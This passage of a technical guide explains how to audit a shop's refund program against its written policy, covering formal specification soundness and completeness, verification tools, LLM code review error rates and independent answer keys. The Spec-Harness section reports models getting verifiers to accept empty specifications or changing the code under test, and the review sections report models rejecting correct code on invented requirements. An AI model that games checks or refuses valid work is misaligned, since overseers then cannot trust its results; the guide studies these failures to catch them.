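A specification can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. A sound specification accepts all correct behaviour, and a complete one rejects all incorrect behaviour. Let *I*(*x*) again be the answer the rule owner intends for case *x*, and let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be true when the postcondition accepts the answer *y*:

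- Sound: *Q*(*x*, *I*(*x*)) is true for every case *x*.
- Complete: *Q*(*x*, *y*) is false for every case *x* and every answer *y* other than *I*(*x*).

The postcondition above is sound for R1 and R2 because a correct refund is never negative or more than the price. It is incomplete because it accepts $0 for a $50 pair of shoes returned on day 30. A specification that rejects every answer is complete but unsound, and no program can satisfy it. Some papers swap the two terms or call soundness "correctness", so readers may want to check the definitions before comparing scores.

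### Scoring a specification with known answers

An auditor can test the specification on cases whose answers management has confirmed, though not on every possible case. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) measures soundness by checking that the specification accepts the correct output of each test case. To measure completeness, Lahiri's tool changes each correct output in up to five ways and counts how many of the resulting wrong outputs the specification rejects. Neither measure needs the program, so an auditor can apply both before anyone writes the code.

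The correct refund for the $50 shoes is $50 for a return on day 30 and $40 for a return on day 45. The wrong amounts might be $0, $40, $49, $51 and $60 for the day 30 return, and $0, $39, $41, $50 and $60 for the day 45 return.

| What the specification requires | Correct amounts accepted | Wrong amounts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Between zero and the price | 2 of 2 | 3 of 10 |
| Full price before day 30, then 80% | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
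| Full price up to day 30, then 80% | 2 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Nothing is acceptable | 0 of 2 | 10 of 10 |

The third specification gets full marks, although it doesn't account for sale items and sets 80% for day 61, where management hasn't decided what should apply. The second would also have got full marks if the auditor had tested day 10 instead of day 30. The measures can therefore detect only errors that affect the chosen cases.

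Some specifications contain statements about every item in a collection, which a computer can't always check by running them. Lahiri's tool replaces the body of the method with one known input and output, then uses the verifier to check whether the postcondition holds. A failed proof doesn't strictly show that the specification rejects an output, but Lahiri argues that this gap is unlikely to matter, because the verifier has just proved the same postcondition for the correct output.

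One specification he tested was for a method that finds the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 had written it, and researchers who reviewed it had rated it strong. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the result should contain 4 and 5, but the specification also accepted 4 alone and 5 alone. It scored 0.6 for completeness. Lahiri later pointed out that it even accepts an empty list. The correction is to require that an item be in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists.

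The same mistake is easy to make with R3. The statement "the program accepts a sale item only if it is faulty" is true of the refund function shown earlier, which refuses every sale item, including faulty ones. The specification exposes that error only if it also requires the program to accept faulty sale items.

Lahiri's tool checked 64 specifications and found at least three that reviewers had rated strong but that accepted wrong answers. It also found mistakes in the test cases, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

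*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a way to use test cases inside Dafny itself. A test for day 30 might look like this:

```dafny
method TestDay30() {
  var refund := Refund(50, 30);
  assert refund == 50;
}
```

When Dafny verifies this test, it uses only the contract of `Refund` (its preconditions and postconditions), not its body. The contract guarantees only that the refund is between $0 and $50, so Dafny can't prove that it is $50. The test therefore fails to verify even if the code pays the right amount, and the failure reveals that the postcondition is too weak.

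### Searching for a second program

Silva and colleagues try to prove whether a specification is weak or strong. They call it weak if two programs can both satisfy it and give different answers to the same input. Their tool, DafnyCert, makes small changes to the program, keeps the versions that still pass verification, and runs them on generated inputs. If one gives a different answer from the original, that version and the input are evidence of weakness that anyone can check.

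To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert uses the verifier to prove that the specification accepts at most one answer for each input. In symbols, if *Q*(*x*, *y*₁) and *Q*(*x*, *y*₂) are both true, then *y*₁ = *y*₂.

The researchers determined whether the specifications for 3,910 methods from two collections were weak or strong, 91% of them automatically, and found that 3,323 were weak. In the hand-labelled collection, the evidence contradicted 20 of 218 labels. In 19 of those cases, people had labelled a weak specification as strong.

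A strong specification can still be wrong. "Full price before day 30, then 80%" is strong because it allows exactly one amount for each return, but it gives the wrong amount on day 30. When the rule leaves a choice open, a weak specification can be right. For example, if the rule allows the common elements of two lists to be returned in either order, a sound specification has to accept both.

### What verifiers accept

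A model that writes both the specification and the proof can get a verifier to accept a specification that requires very little of the program. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of Java methods, written by six models and two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and most of those had no formal annotations at all, so the program had nothing to violate. In another 5.6% of the total, the model had changed the code.

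The researchers then applied measures like Lahiri's to all but two of the specifications. Only 35.6% of these both accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

Spec-Harness also scores preconditions, because a bad one can make a proof worthless. If the precondition of `Refund` were `days < 1 && days > 30`, no return could satisfy it, and the verifier would accept any postcondition. The verifier accepted specifications from Houdini, one of the older tools, at the highest rate. But in 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input. An auditor should therefore check that the precondition allows ordinary returns, such as the shoes returned on day 30.

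Most of the models in this comparison are old, and the researchers removed meaningful names from the code, so a current model with a written policy should do better than 35.6%. Newer agents also improved when they could see the scores while they worked. The share of adequate specifications from OpenAI's Codex rose from 60% to 75% on one set of tasks and from 25% to 41% on another. Anthropic's Claude Code also wrote more adequate specifications, but fewer of its specifications passed the verifier, because a stronger statement is harder to prove.

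In that study, the existing code supplied the correct outputs. For an audit, they have to come from the business rule.

### Errors in published reference specifications

Researchers who compare models often use a reference specification as the standard of correctness. Feng and colleagues, who built LeetProof, reported defective specifications in 16 of the 189 entries in VERINA, a benchmark of verified programming tasks, and in 18 of the 161 in another, CLEVER. In 28 of these 34 cases, the postcondition accepted wrong answers. VERINA's maintainers acknowledged and addressed 15 of their 16 cases.

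LeetProof looks for such defects by taking a test case and searching at random for a second answer that the specification accepts. One specification it drafted was for a program that decides whether a list is a rotated sorted list, such as 3, 4, 1, 2. The draft required the list to have this property whenever the program answered "true", but put no condition on the answer "false". The search found that the draft accepted "false" for a list that had the property, so a program that always answered "false" would have passed.

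Random search took nine minutes to find 13 of the defects in VERINA. Comparing specifications by formal proof took about eight hours and helped raise the total to 16. Feng and colleagues also compared LeetProof's own specifications with the intended meaning of 188 VERINA problems and judged three to be wrong and two stricter than necessary. The three wrong ones imposed limits that the test cases happened to satisfy, so testing couldn't detect the errors. One of them also applied an input limit to the output.

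A specification for the shop could contain a similar error. If every test case involved shoes and jackets that cost less than $500, the specification could cap refunds at $500 and still pass every test. The error would appear only when someone returned a more expensive item.

### Solving a problem without being able to specify it

A model that can write a correct program may still write a wrong specification for it. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The specifications were for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and the researchers converted them into code that could run on test cases. Competitors had written some of these cases to break each other's solutions, so the cases were good at exposing subtle errors.

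Each specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the researchers had checked only that the specifications accepted what they should, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77%.

They then checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex could solve the 187 problems it had specified incorrectly. It had written correct Python programs for 153 of them, or 82%. Some of the incorrect specifications may reflect difficulty with Verus, although the agents had its documentation and worked examples. Newer models would probably score higher. Still, a correct program is poor evidence that the same model's specification is correct.

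The paper illustrates this kind of error with a program meant to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from 0, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification that requires only that the program return a position containing 20 would also accept position 3.

Agarwal and colleagues also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own specifications that tests had shown to be wrong. It approved 49 of them, or 26%. A model from another company might have done better, but the result is a good reason to run test cases wherever they exist.

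### Translating the specification back

Test cases can't reveal a missing rule if nobody wrote a case for it. Back-translation, which turns a formal specification into plain language, lets a reviewer compare the specification with the whole policy. A back-translation of the postcondition at the start of this section might read, "The refund is never negative and never exceeds the price." Anyone who compares that with R1 can see that the postcondition doesn't require a full refund.

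A model that has read the policy may describe what the specification should say instead of what it does say. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, prevent this by dividing the work into two blind steps:

1. One model sees the formal statement, but not the original requirement, and explains in plain English what the statement guarantees.
2. A second model sees the requirement and that explanation, but not the formal statement, and decides whether they promise the same thing. If they don't, it names the difference.

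In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the formal statement specified removing the last. A program that removed the last element therefore passed verification. The first model wrote that the result contained "all elements except the last one", and the second reported the mismatch.

To measure how well this works, the researchers assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in the proof languages Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In about a third of the pairs, they had rewritten the statement without changing its meaning, for example by adding a condition that is always true. A judge that flagged every edited statement would therefore do badly.

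Each score below averages the percentage of matching pairs a method accepts and the percentage of mismatched pairs it flags. Random guessing would score about 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the explanations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the judging. The "hints" are a list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch, and claimcheck's judge also received this list.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
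|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| One call with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The gain over a plain single call was 8.2 to 9.8 points, but about half of it came from the hints. Amster and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. Letting the first model see the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points and, as the researchers had expected, made the system miss more mismatches. Showing the judge the formal statement as well as the explanation lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, and then removing the explanation lowered it by another 2.8 to 6.0.

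Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck caught fewer mismatches than the single call with hints, 88.4% compared with 95.9%. On Dafny, which is closest to ordinary program specifications, it caught slightly more. An auditor who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss an error could run both methods and look into anything either one flags.

The advantage nearly disappeared with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge. It scored between 92.2 and 95.6 in a single call with hints, and adding the back-translation changed this by less than a point. In that comparison, the judge also saw the formal statement. This version had done worse than fully blind judging with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so blind judging might still have helped Gemini. The researchers also cite an earlier study, using DeepSeek-V3, in which back-translation did worse than direct comparison.

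The benchmark consists mostly of competition mathematics, and many of its mismatches are easy to spot because the formal statement is the negation of the correct one. Its Dafny part uses short textbook programs. The method has yet to be tested on a long benefits policy, but a back-translation takes little effort to produce and gives a reviewer something to compare with the policy line by line.

### How well people read formal specifications

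It would help if rule owners could check the formal version of a rule themselves, but experiments suggest that most people, including programmers, do this badly. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, some with experience of formal methods. The specifications limited how a robot could move in a simple game of capture the flag, and participants had to decide whether every permitted route would win.

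Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues were right 45% of the time, with three possible answers to choose from. They tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right when a specification ensured that the robot would win and usually wrong when it allowed the robot to lose. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy somewhat, but those who had it were especially prone to overconfidence. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described such specifications as understandable to people, and none had tested this on anyone.

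Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this by making some participants work through examples. Before approving a specification, they had to draw three permitted routes that won the game, and before rejecting one, a permitted route that lost. All 55 participants now had only two answers to choose from, and overall accuracy was 65%. The groups that drew routes took about twice as long as the group that didn't, but were not significantly more accurate.

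Winning routes are weak evidence that a specification is correct, because a faulty one usually allows plenty of them. One participant did better by imagining that the robot wanted to lose and checking whether the specification would let it. An auditor can do the same by imagining a shop that wants to pay as little as possible. For the postcondition at the start of this section, this leads directly to the program that pays nothing.

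These experiments involved robots and an unfamiliar notation, but programmers also struggle with short specifications in a language they know. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with postconditions written by models. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident about both, and more experienced programmers did no better.

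The gap was widest for a function that returns the common elements of two lists without duplicates. Of those who saw the correct postcondition, 92% judged it correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the error. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the incorrect postcondition required the result to be 1, 1 instead of 1. An incorrect postcondition in this study was one that rejected a right answer, so the figures don't show how often people overlook a postcondition that accepts wrong answers.

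Plain-language comments beside the postconditions didn't improve accuracy. Programmers were less accurate with comments that left out one of the conditions than with exact comments, and more confident than with no comment. An incomplete back-translation could likewise reassure a manager who has no way of checking it. It's safer to show management specific cases that the specification gets wrong or leaves open, as with disputed readings of the policy. In a follow-up with ten programmers, those who thought a postcondition was wrong had usually found an example that broke it.

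### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because they can make the later ones unnecessary. For the refund specification, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Confirm that there is a postcondition, that the precondition admits ordinary returns, and that the model hasn't altered the code or the specification to get a proof through.
2. Run the cases that management has confirmed, with their correct answers and with several wrong ones.
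3. Try to satisfy the specification with a bad program, such as one that pays nothing or refuses every sale item, and then let a tool search for others.
4. Have one model translate the specification back without seeing the policy, and compare the result with R1 to R4 to find anything missing or added.
5. Turn each remaining discrepancy into a case with dates and amounts, and ask management to decide it.

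A proof is worth much effort only after these checks. If someone later changes the specification to make a proof succeed, the auditor needs to repeat them.

All these checks compare the specification with the written policy or with answers people have already given, and both can differ from what management wants. Suppose a customer orders two $60 jackets with free shipping and returns one because its zip is broken. R4 makes no exception for faulty items, so a specification that follows it exactly deducts $8 and refunds $52. That specification would pass the test cases, the search for a second answer and the back-translation. Management may never have intended to charge a customer for returning a broken jacket, but someone would have to ask them to find out.

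## Using models to read the code against the rules

A model can also compare a program with the policy by reading its code, without running it or using a formal specification. An auditor might do this when the program won't start without a live database and a payment service, or to find out whether any part of a large program applies R4. The result is only the model's judgement, and in experiments models have rejected correct code, accepted faulty code and given unreliable reasons for both.

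### From a rule to a verdict

For each rule, the model goes through four steps:

1. It splits the rule into points that code can satisfy or break. R1 has four: the period includes day 30, the count starts on delivery, the refund is the price paid, and the customer receives money.
2. It traces the code that decides each point, from where a return request enters the program through every function and setting that affects the answer.
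3. It cites the file and line that settle the point, and works out what the code does in a specific case.
4. It returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown".

Suppose the shop's program works out the number of days like this before it calls `refund`:

```python
def days_since_delivery(order, today):
    # R1: the return period starts on delivery
    return (today - order.placed_on).days
```

The name and the comment both match R1, but the function counts from the order date. For the 3 April return discussed earlier, it gives 33 days instead of 28, so the customer gets store credit instead of a full refund. A search for "delivery" would find this function and suggest that the program follows the rule. *Uncovering Gaps Between RFC Updates and TCP/IP Implementations* (2025) reports 15 inconsistencies between internet standards and the code that implements them, and uses keywords in file and function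 names only as a first filter.

The model's report on the refund program might include these points:

| Point to check | Evidence in the code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| R1 includes day 30 | `if days < 30` excludes it | Fail |
| R1 counts from delivery | `days_since_delivery` subtracts the order date | Fail |
| R2 gives 80% as store credit | `return 0.80 * item.price_paid, "store credit"` | Pass |
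| R3 lets customers return faulty sale items | `if item.on_sale` refuses every sale item | Fail |
| R4 deducts $8 when returns take an order below $100 | No code reads the order total | Fail or unknown |

If the model searched the whole program, the missing code for R4 is an error. If a separate payment service might make the deduction and the model can't see that service's code, the verdict should be "unknown".

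Misleading names also occur in real code. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two proposed fixes to Django, a framework for building websites. Both tried to print the last two digits of years before 1000. One of them called `format`. Python's built-in function of that name would have worked, but the file defined its own `format`, which accepts only dates, so the fix would have crashed. A model that reasoned freely concluded that the two fixes did the same thing, while a model that had to trace every call found the file's definition.

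Ugare and Chandra made models trace calls by giving them a template to fill in with the changes, each test's path through the code and a conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict whether the two fixes in each of 170 difficult pairs would produce the same test results. The template raised its accuracy from 78% to 89% but nearly tripled the number of steps. The model still sometimes assumed what a function did, or guessed from the name when it couldn't see an outside library's code. When the researchers asked it to locate bugs, it kept overlooking a configuration class that the failing test didn't call directly. It could miss a 30-day limit in the shop's settings file in the same way.

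A model may skip the evidence even when a template calls for it. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program to control the process. The model submits its findings, and the program rejects a verdict if a required finding is missing or contradicts the verdict. In a test on 128 proposed fixes, half of them bad, the F₁ score of one model, GLM-5, for spotting the bad ones rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The program can confirm that a cited line exists but not that the model interpreted it correctly, so a person still has to read the lines behind important verdicts.

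When the code can run, the auditor should also turn each "fail" into a test, such as the 3 April return. In a second experiment, He and colleagues counted a suspected crash or leak only after their program reproduced it.

### An audit of a car's WiFi software

In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) tried this kind of audit on the security of an in-vehicle WiFi system. They used two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. Zhou works for the car maker NIO, and the other two work at universities.

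The first agent, ruleMiner, reads the requirements sentence by sentence and keeps only the rules that a program could demonstrably break. It doesn't turn words like "strong" or "random" into rules unless the document provides a way to measure them. It lists contradictory and unclear requirements separately, and found 75 such issues in 222 items. One requirement was that passwords contain uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and special characters, but the example given with it didn't meet that rule, and nobody had noticed for more than a year.

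The agent sometimes extracted different rules from the same document, even with its randomness setting at zero, so the researchers ran it up to three times and pooled the results. Pooling recovers rules that a single run missed, but it can also keep a made-up rule from a single run, and it can't recover a rule that every run misses. The researchers checked the WiFi rules by hand and found no incorrect ones.

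The second agent, codeAuditor, turned each rule into concrete points, such as a minimum length or the event that triggers an action. It then checked the code, its settings and the calls between files against these points. The WiFi code was mature and had passed its earlier tests, but codeAuditor returned eight "fail" or "unknown" findings. One was a high-priority defect, which the developers fixed. Zhou and colleagues found no false alarms among the findings they inspected, but they don't say how many that was. A few findings remained in dispute because the company lacked complete records of which code implements which requirement.

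One requirement was that the WiFi hotspot should switch off automatically when the system was "not in use", a state it didn't define. ruleMiner marked the rule as low-confidence. codeAuditor then reported a mismatch with high confidence, because the code checked some local signs of inactivity instead of the state of the whole system. The researchers classify this as a defect in the requirement rather than a coding bug. That seems right. The model could identify what triggers the switch-off, but nobody can say the trigger is wrong until the rule owner defines "not in use".

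The study didn't measure recall, the share of real problems that the agents found, so the number of errors in the code that passed is unknown. The researchers report that the method could check more than half of the requirements that previously needed testing. But they don't report how many of its "pass" verdicts were right, and they call their figures preliminary.

### How often models reject correct code

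Controlled experiments have produced many more false alarms than the WiFi audit. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected over 700 short programming exercises, each with a correct and a faulty solution. They asked five models whether each solution met the written requirement, using three prompts. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, on two collections of exercises:

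| What the model had to provide | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: faulty code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 58.5% | 6.6% |
| A verdict and a reason | 34.1% | 1.2% | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| A verdict, a reason and a fix | 36.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% | 5.4% |

Asking for a reason and a fix had a much larger effect on GPT-4o, raising the share of correct HumanEval solutions it rejected from 26% to 73%. Current models probably do better than either model. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because an exercise can have several valid readings and the reference solution may reflect only one. In an audit, the right verdict in those cases would be "unknown".

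The researchers sorted the reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. In almost half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement the exercise didn't contain, and in 13%, on a boundary error that didn't exist. A model might similarly reject the refund program for not asking for a receipt, which the policy never mentions. To discourage this, the auditor can require the model to support every "fail" by quoting the rule and giving a case with the expected and actual results.

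The model's own fix can also expose a false alarm. Suppose a model rejects `days <= 60` and proposes `days < 61`. The two conditions are equivalent for whole days, so the objection was unfounded. Jin and Chen automated this check by running the original and the fixed code on the exercise's tests and on extra generated inputs. In a new run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the check cut wrong rejections from 46% to 9% on HumanEval and from 61% to 27% on MBPP, while wrong acceptances rose by about a percentage point or less. The method needs tests with trustworthy answers, which an auditor would have to write from the rules.

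When models correctly rejected faulty code, they nearly always described the symptom accurately but were less reliable about the type of mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the type in 58% to 75% of cases, depending on the collection. Some of the mismatches come from how mistakes are labeled. In one example, a loop that counts digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model reported this but classified it as missing logic, while the reference label was "wrong value". A developer could have fixed the bug from either description.

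The evidence is mixed on whether models check code more accurately when they list a rule's points before reading the code. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, found that this step raised the share of correct HumanEval solutions that GPT-4o accepted from 52% to 72%, but lowered the share on MBPP from 64% to 48%. They tested only correct code, so their results don't show whether the step also made the model miss more faults.

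Models can also be too lenient. Before He and colleagues added their evidence requirements, Qwen3-Next-80B caught almost none of the 64 bad fixes. Those fixes were changes to real projects, where the relevant code may be spread over many files, while the exercises fit on a screen. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model is generally too strict or too lenient, and has to test it on the kind of code being audited.

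### Agreement between runs and between models

Running the same model again is a poor test of whether it was right. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements against fixed instructions. Each model judged each text 90 times. Repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, but the reasons given for them often changed.

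To measure this, Shergadwala grouped similar reasons and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. When the question was whether a review had at most 200 words, the share was only 19%. A model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and answer "yes" both times. When the task was to find at least two project examples in the text, the share was 96%. A changing reason is not always a mistake, since two different phrases can both show that a statement is "action-oriented". But a text has only one word count, so at least one of the two counts must be wrong.

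The study didn't measure whether the verdicts were correct, and it left out conditional instructions, such as "if the employee is eligible, mention promotion". A judge reading a text that doesn't mention promotion can't tell whether the employee was ineligible or the writer ignored the instruction. A model that reads code doesn't have this problem, because it can see the condition. But nearly all business rules are conditional, and the study doesn't show how stable models' verdicts are on those.

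Different models disagree with each other much more than repeated runs of one model do. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) wrote 30 criteria based on GitHub's documentation for workflows, the files that tell GitHub how to build and test a program. Four small open models checked 95 workflows against each criterion, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable". All four agreed on 27% of the 2,850 checks, three agreed on 39%, and the other 35% had no clear majority. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28.

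Many of the disagreements concerned rules that didn't apply. Some models flagged missing input validation in workflows that took no user input. Others flagged a lack of explicit error handling, although the build tool already stops when something fails. The criteria were part of the cause, since one was only that a workflow "should follow security and maintainability best practices". Larger models would probably agree more often, but that criterion would still not define those practices.

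Abrokwah and Ghaleb used GPT-5 to settle the split cases. It sided with the most common answer in 57% of them, and human reviewers then examined a sample of the rest. The researchers report that GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 87% of 79 cases. But on 295 items checked by hand, it was right only 48% of the time, about the same as Phi-4, one of the small models. They don't explain why the two results differ. The 295 items came from disputed cases, so GPT-5 would presumably do better on ordinary ones, but an auditor shouldn't let a stronger model settle disagreements alone.

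### Chains of exceptions

A model that checks code against a rule also has to work out what the rule requires, which is harder when exceptions have exceptions of their own. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models a set of rules and the facts of a case, and asked whether the person was eligible or an insurance claim was covered. They wrote 225 cases based on UK immigration rules, an invented spacecraft law and an insurance policy.

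Under the spacecraft law, crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. One line of code can express the exemptions:

```python
exempt = (age >= 60 and not orbital) or hours >= 1000
```

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence is therefore exempt, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this person every time. In March 2026, it got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right and rejected eligible people in the other seven. The researchers ran those seven cases ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped.

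Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately reduced wrong rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrong acceptances. Accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

By April, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right with the original prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had fallen from 62 to 60, though neither model's name had changed. On 20 harder insurance cases, the four model configurations tested got between 18 and 20 right. Newer models have come out since, so chains of this length are probably less of a problem now. Simpson and colleagues work for a company developing a rival rule engine. The engine's perfect score in their tests isn't surprising, because they measured it against its own encoding of the rules. But the changes between March and April are a good reason to retest a model regularly.

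### Choosing between a model and a test

Shergadwala recommends using code for anything that code can verify and keeping models for questions of meaning. Code can verify many written rules. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), researchers turned 823 written policies from 12 software projects into executable checks. Coding agents violated 43% of the policies that applied to their work. Nearly half of the violations happened during the work, so an audit of the finished code alone could have missed them.

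For the refund program, the auditor could divide the work like this:

| Question | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| What does a customer get on days 30, 31 and 60? | Tests with confirmed answers |
| Does the program ever deduct shipping twice? | A property-based test |
| Does any code apply R4? | A model, then a test with a whole order |
| Can staff issue refunds through another page that skips R1 to R3? | A model, then a trial on that page |
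| Does the program wait for a clerk to decide whether an item is faulty? | A model, then a trial return |
| Does the email to the customer describe the policy correctly? | A model, then a person |

Reading the code is most useful for finding missing rules and alternative routes through the program, because a test covers only the routes its author knows about. Tests are better for amounts, dates and nested exceptions, where a computer can try every relevant combination.

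### Calibrating the model

Before relying on a model's verdicts, the auditor should measure its error rates on code with known answers. The auditor starts with a version of the refund program that gives the right result in every case management has confirmed, then makes copies and plants one defect in each. One copy might count from the order date in a function called `days_since_delivery`. Another might load the free-shipping minimum but never use it.

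The set should also include correct copies written differently, such as with `days < 31` instead of `days <= 30`, to see whether the model flags harmless changes. A few questions should have no settled answer, such as what happens on day 61, to see whether the model returns "unknown". Nothing given to the model should reveal which copies are faulty, and a "fail" should count only if the model identifies the planted defect.

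Suppose the model catches 18 of 20 planted defects and wrongly fails 6 of 20 correct points. The auditor then uses it on a program with 200 points to check, of which 10 are actually wrong. At those rates, it would flag 9 of the 10 errors but also 57 of the 190 correct points. Only about one in seven of its 66 "fail" verdicts would be correct, and one error would remain among the 134 passes. At ten minutes each, checking the "fail" verdicts would take eleven hours, so it may be worth improving the prompt or adding tests first.

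These rates are rough. With only 20 defects, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Planted defects may also be easier to find than real ones, so the auditor should add past errors from the organisation's own programs, using the code from before and after each fix. The auditor needs to rerun the whole set whenever the model or the prompt changes, and occasionally even when neither seems to have changed.

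The auditor should also check by hand a random sample of the "pass" verdicts on the real program. The sample may reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to plant and that the model reading the code missed, perhaps because it made the same mistake about a rule as the model that wrote the code.

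## Comparing the program's decisions with independent records

Suppose an analyst at the shop takes "within 30 days" in R1 to mean 30 days from purchase and never asks management. The analyst explains the policy to the model that writes the refund program, then works out the refunds for 500 sample returns. The program matches all 500 answers. But for the 3 April return discussed earlier, the program and the analyst's answer key both give $32 in store credit instead of the $40 refund management intended.

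More sample returns wouldn't help, because the analyst would misread R1 in those too. The auditor needs an independent record of correct decisions, made by someone other than the people or models that interpreted the rule for the program. If clerks worked out last year's refunds by hand and counted from delivery, the auditor could find the misreading by comparing the program's decisions with theirs.

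### Answer keys that break their own rule

Published answer keys have errors too. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined nine public benchmarks that test whether models can apply written policies. One uses a tax form on which the taxpayer must subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The program that produced the answer key did not replace negative results with zero. In one case it carried forward −$1,090, so the key showed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Running the same program again would have repeated the error. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 answers.

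Errors can also cancel out. In another benchmark, a taxpayer and her dependent father were each entitled to a $2,000 exemption. The reference program counted the father twice and left out the taxpayer, which gave the correct total of $4,000. If the records contain intermediate amounts, an auditor should therefore compare those as well as the final amounts.

The comparison software also needs to be checked. One benchmark's scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. After Xiao and Cai fixed this and a fault in how the scorer handled zero, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for the three models they tested.

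### Where independent answers come from

An auditor has four main sources of independent answers, and each can be wrong in its own way.

| Source | What it offers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | What staff or customers did in real cases | They made mistakes, or knew facts that the record omits |
| An official or established calculator | Answers to any case the auditor enters | It approximates, or leaves out some rules or years |
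| A separately built program | A second interpretation of the same rule | Its builders share the misreading, or copied from the first program |
| The old system, run beside the new one | Answers to the cases arriving now | Its errors look like correct answers |

Past decisions are hard to interpret when the record is incomplete. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, has compared its tax calculations with taxpayers' own figures. NBER's *SAS tax calculator* warns that a difference may come from an error by the calculator, the taxpayer or the data editor, or from a different definition of tax liability. Some public tax data also omit or alter details to protect privacy. NBER's *Weak Test of Accuracy* says these changes are another possible explanation for most discrepancies, which makes programming errors hard to find.

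NBER also runs TAXSIM, a tax calculator for researchers. The *Taxsim FAQ* describes errors under $25 as "not significant". That tolerance may be fine for economic research, but it is too loose for checking R4, where the whole shipping deduction is only $8. TAXSIM has also made larger mistakes. *Explanations of known differences between Tax-Calculator and TAXSIM-35* describes a case where TAXSIM calculated a $196.22 credit for a 19-year-old, although the minimum age for the credit was 25. Tax-Calculator, a separately built program, correctly calculated no credit.

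Separately built programs can become less independent over time. PolicyEngine's *The next chapter of TAXSIM* reports that PolicyEngine, an open-source model of taxes and benefits, and TAXSIM have been checked against each other since 2021 on thousands of households. Such comparisons help find errors, but each correction can also make the programs more alike, so later agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. PolicyEngine now offers a replacement for TAXSIM that sends returns for years before 2021 to TAXSIM itself, so comparing the replacement with TAXSIM on a 2015 return would compare TAXSIM with itself.

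To run the old and new programs side by side, the shop would let the old one pay refunds while the new one only calculates them. Both programs need the same data, including the refunds customers actually received. Otherwise, a difference in one refund would cause differences in later refunds on the same order. The trial also has to last long enough to include unusual periods, such as the weeks after a sale. But if both programs contain `days < 30`, they will calculate the same wrong refund for day 30, no matter how long the trial lasts.

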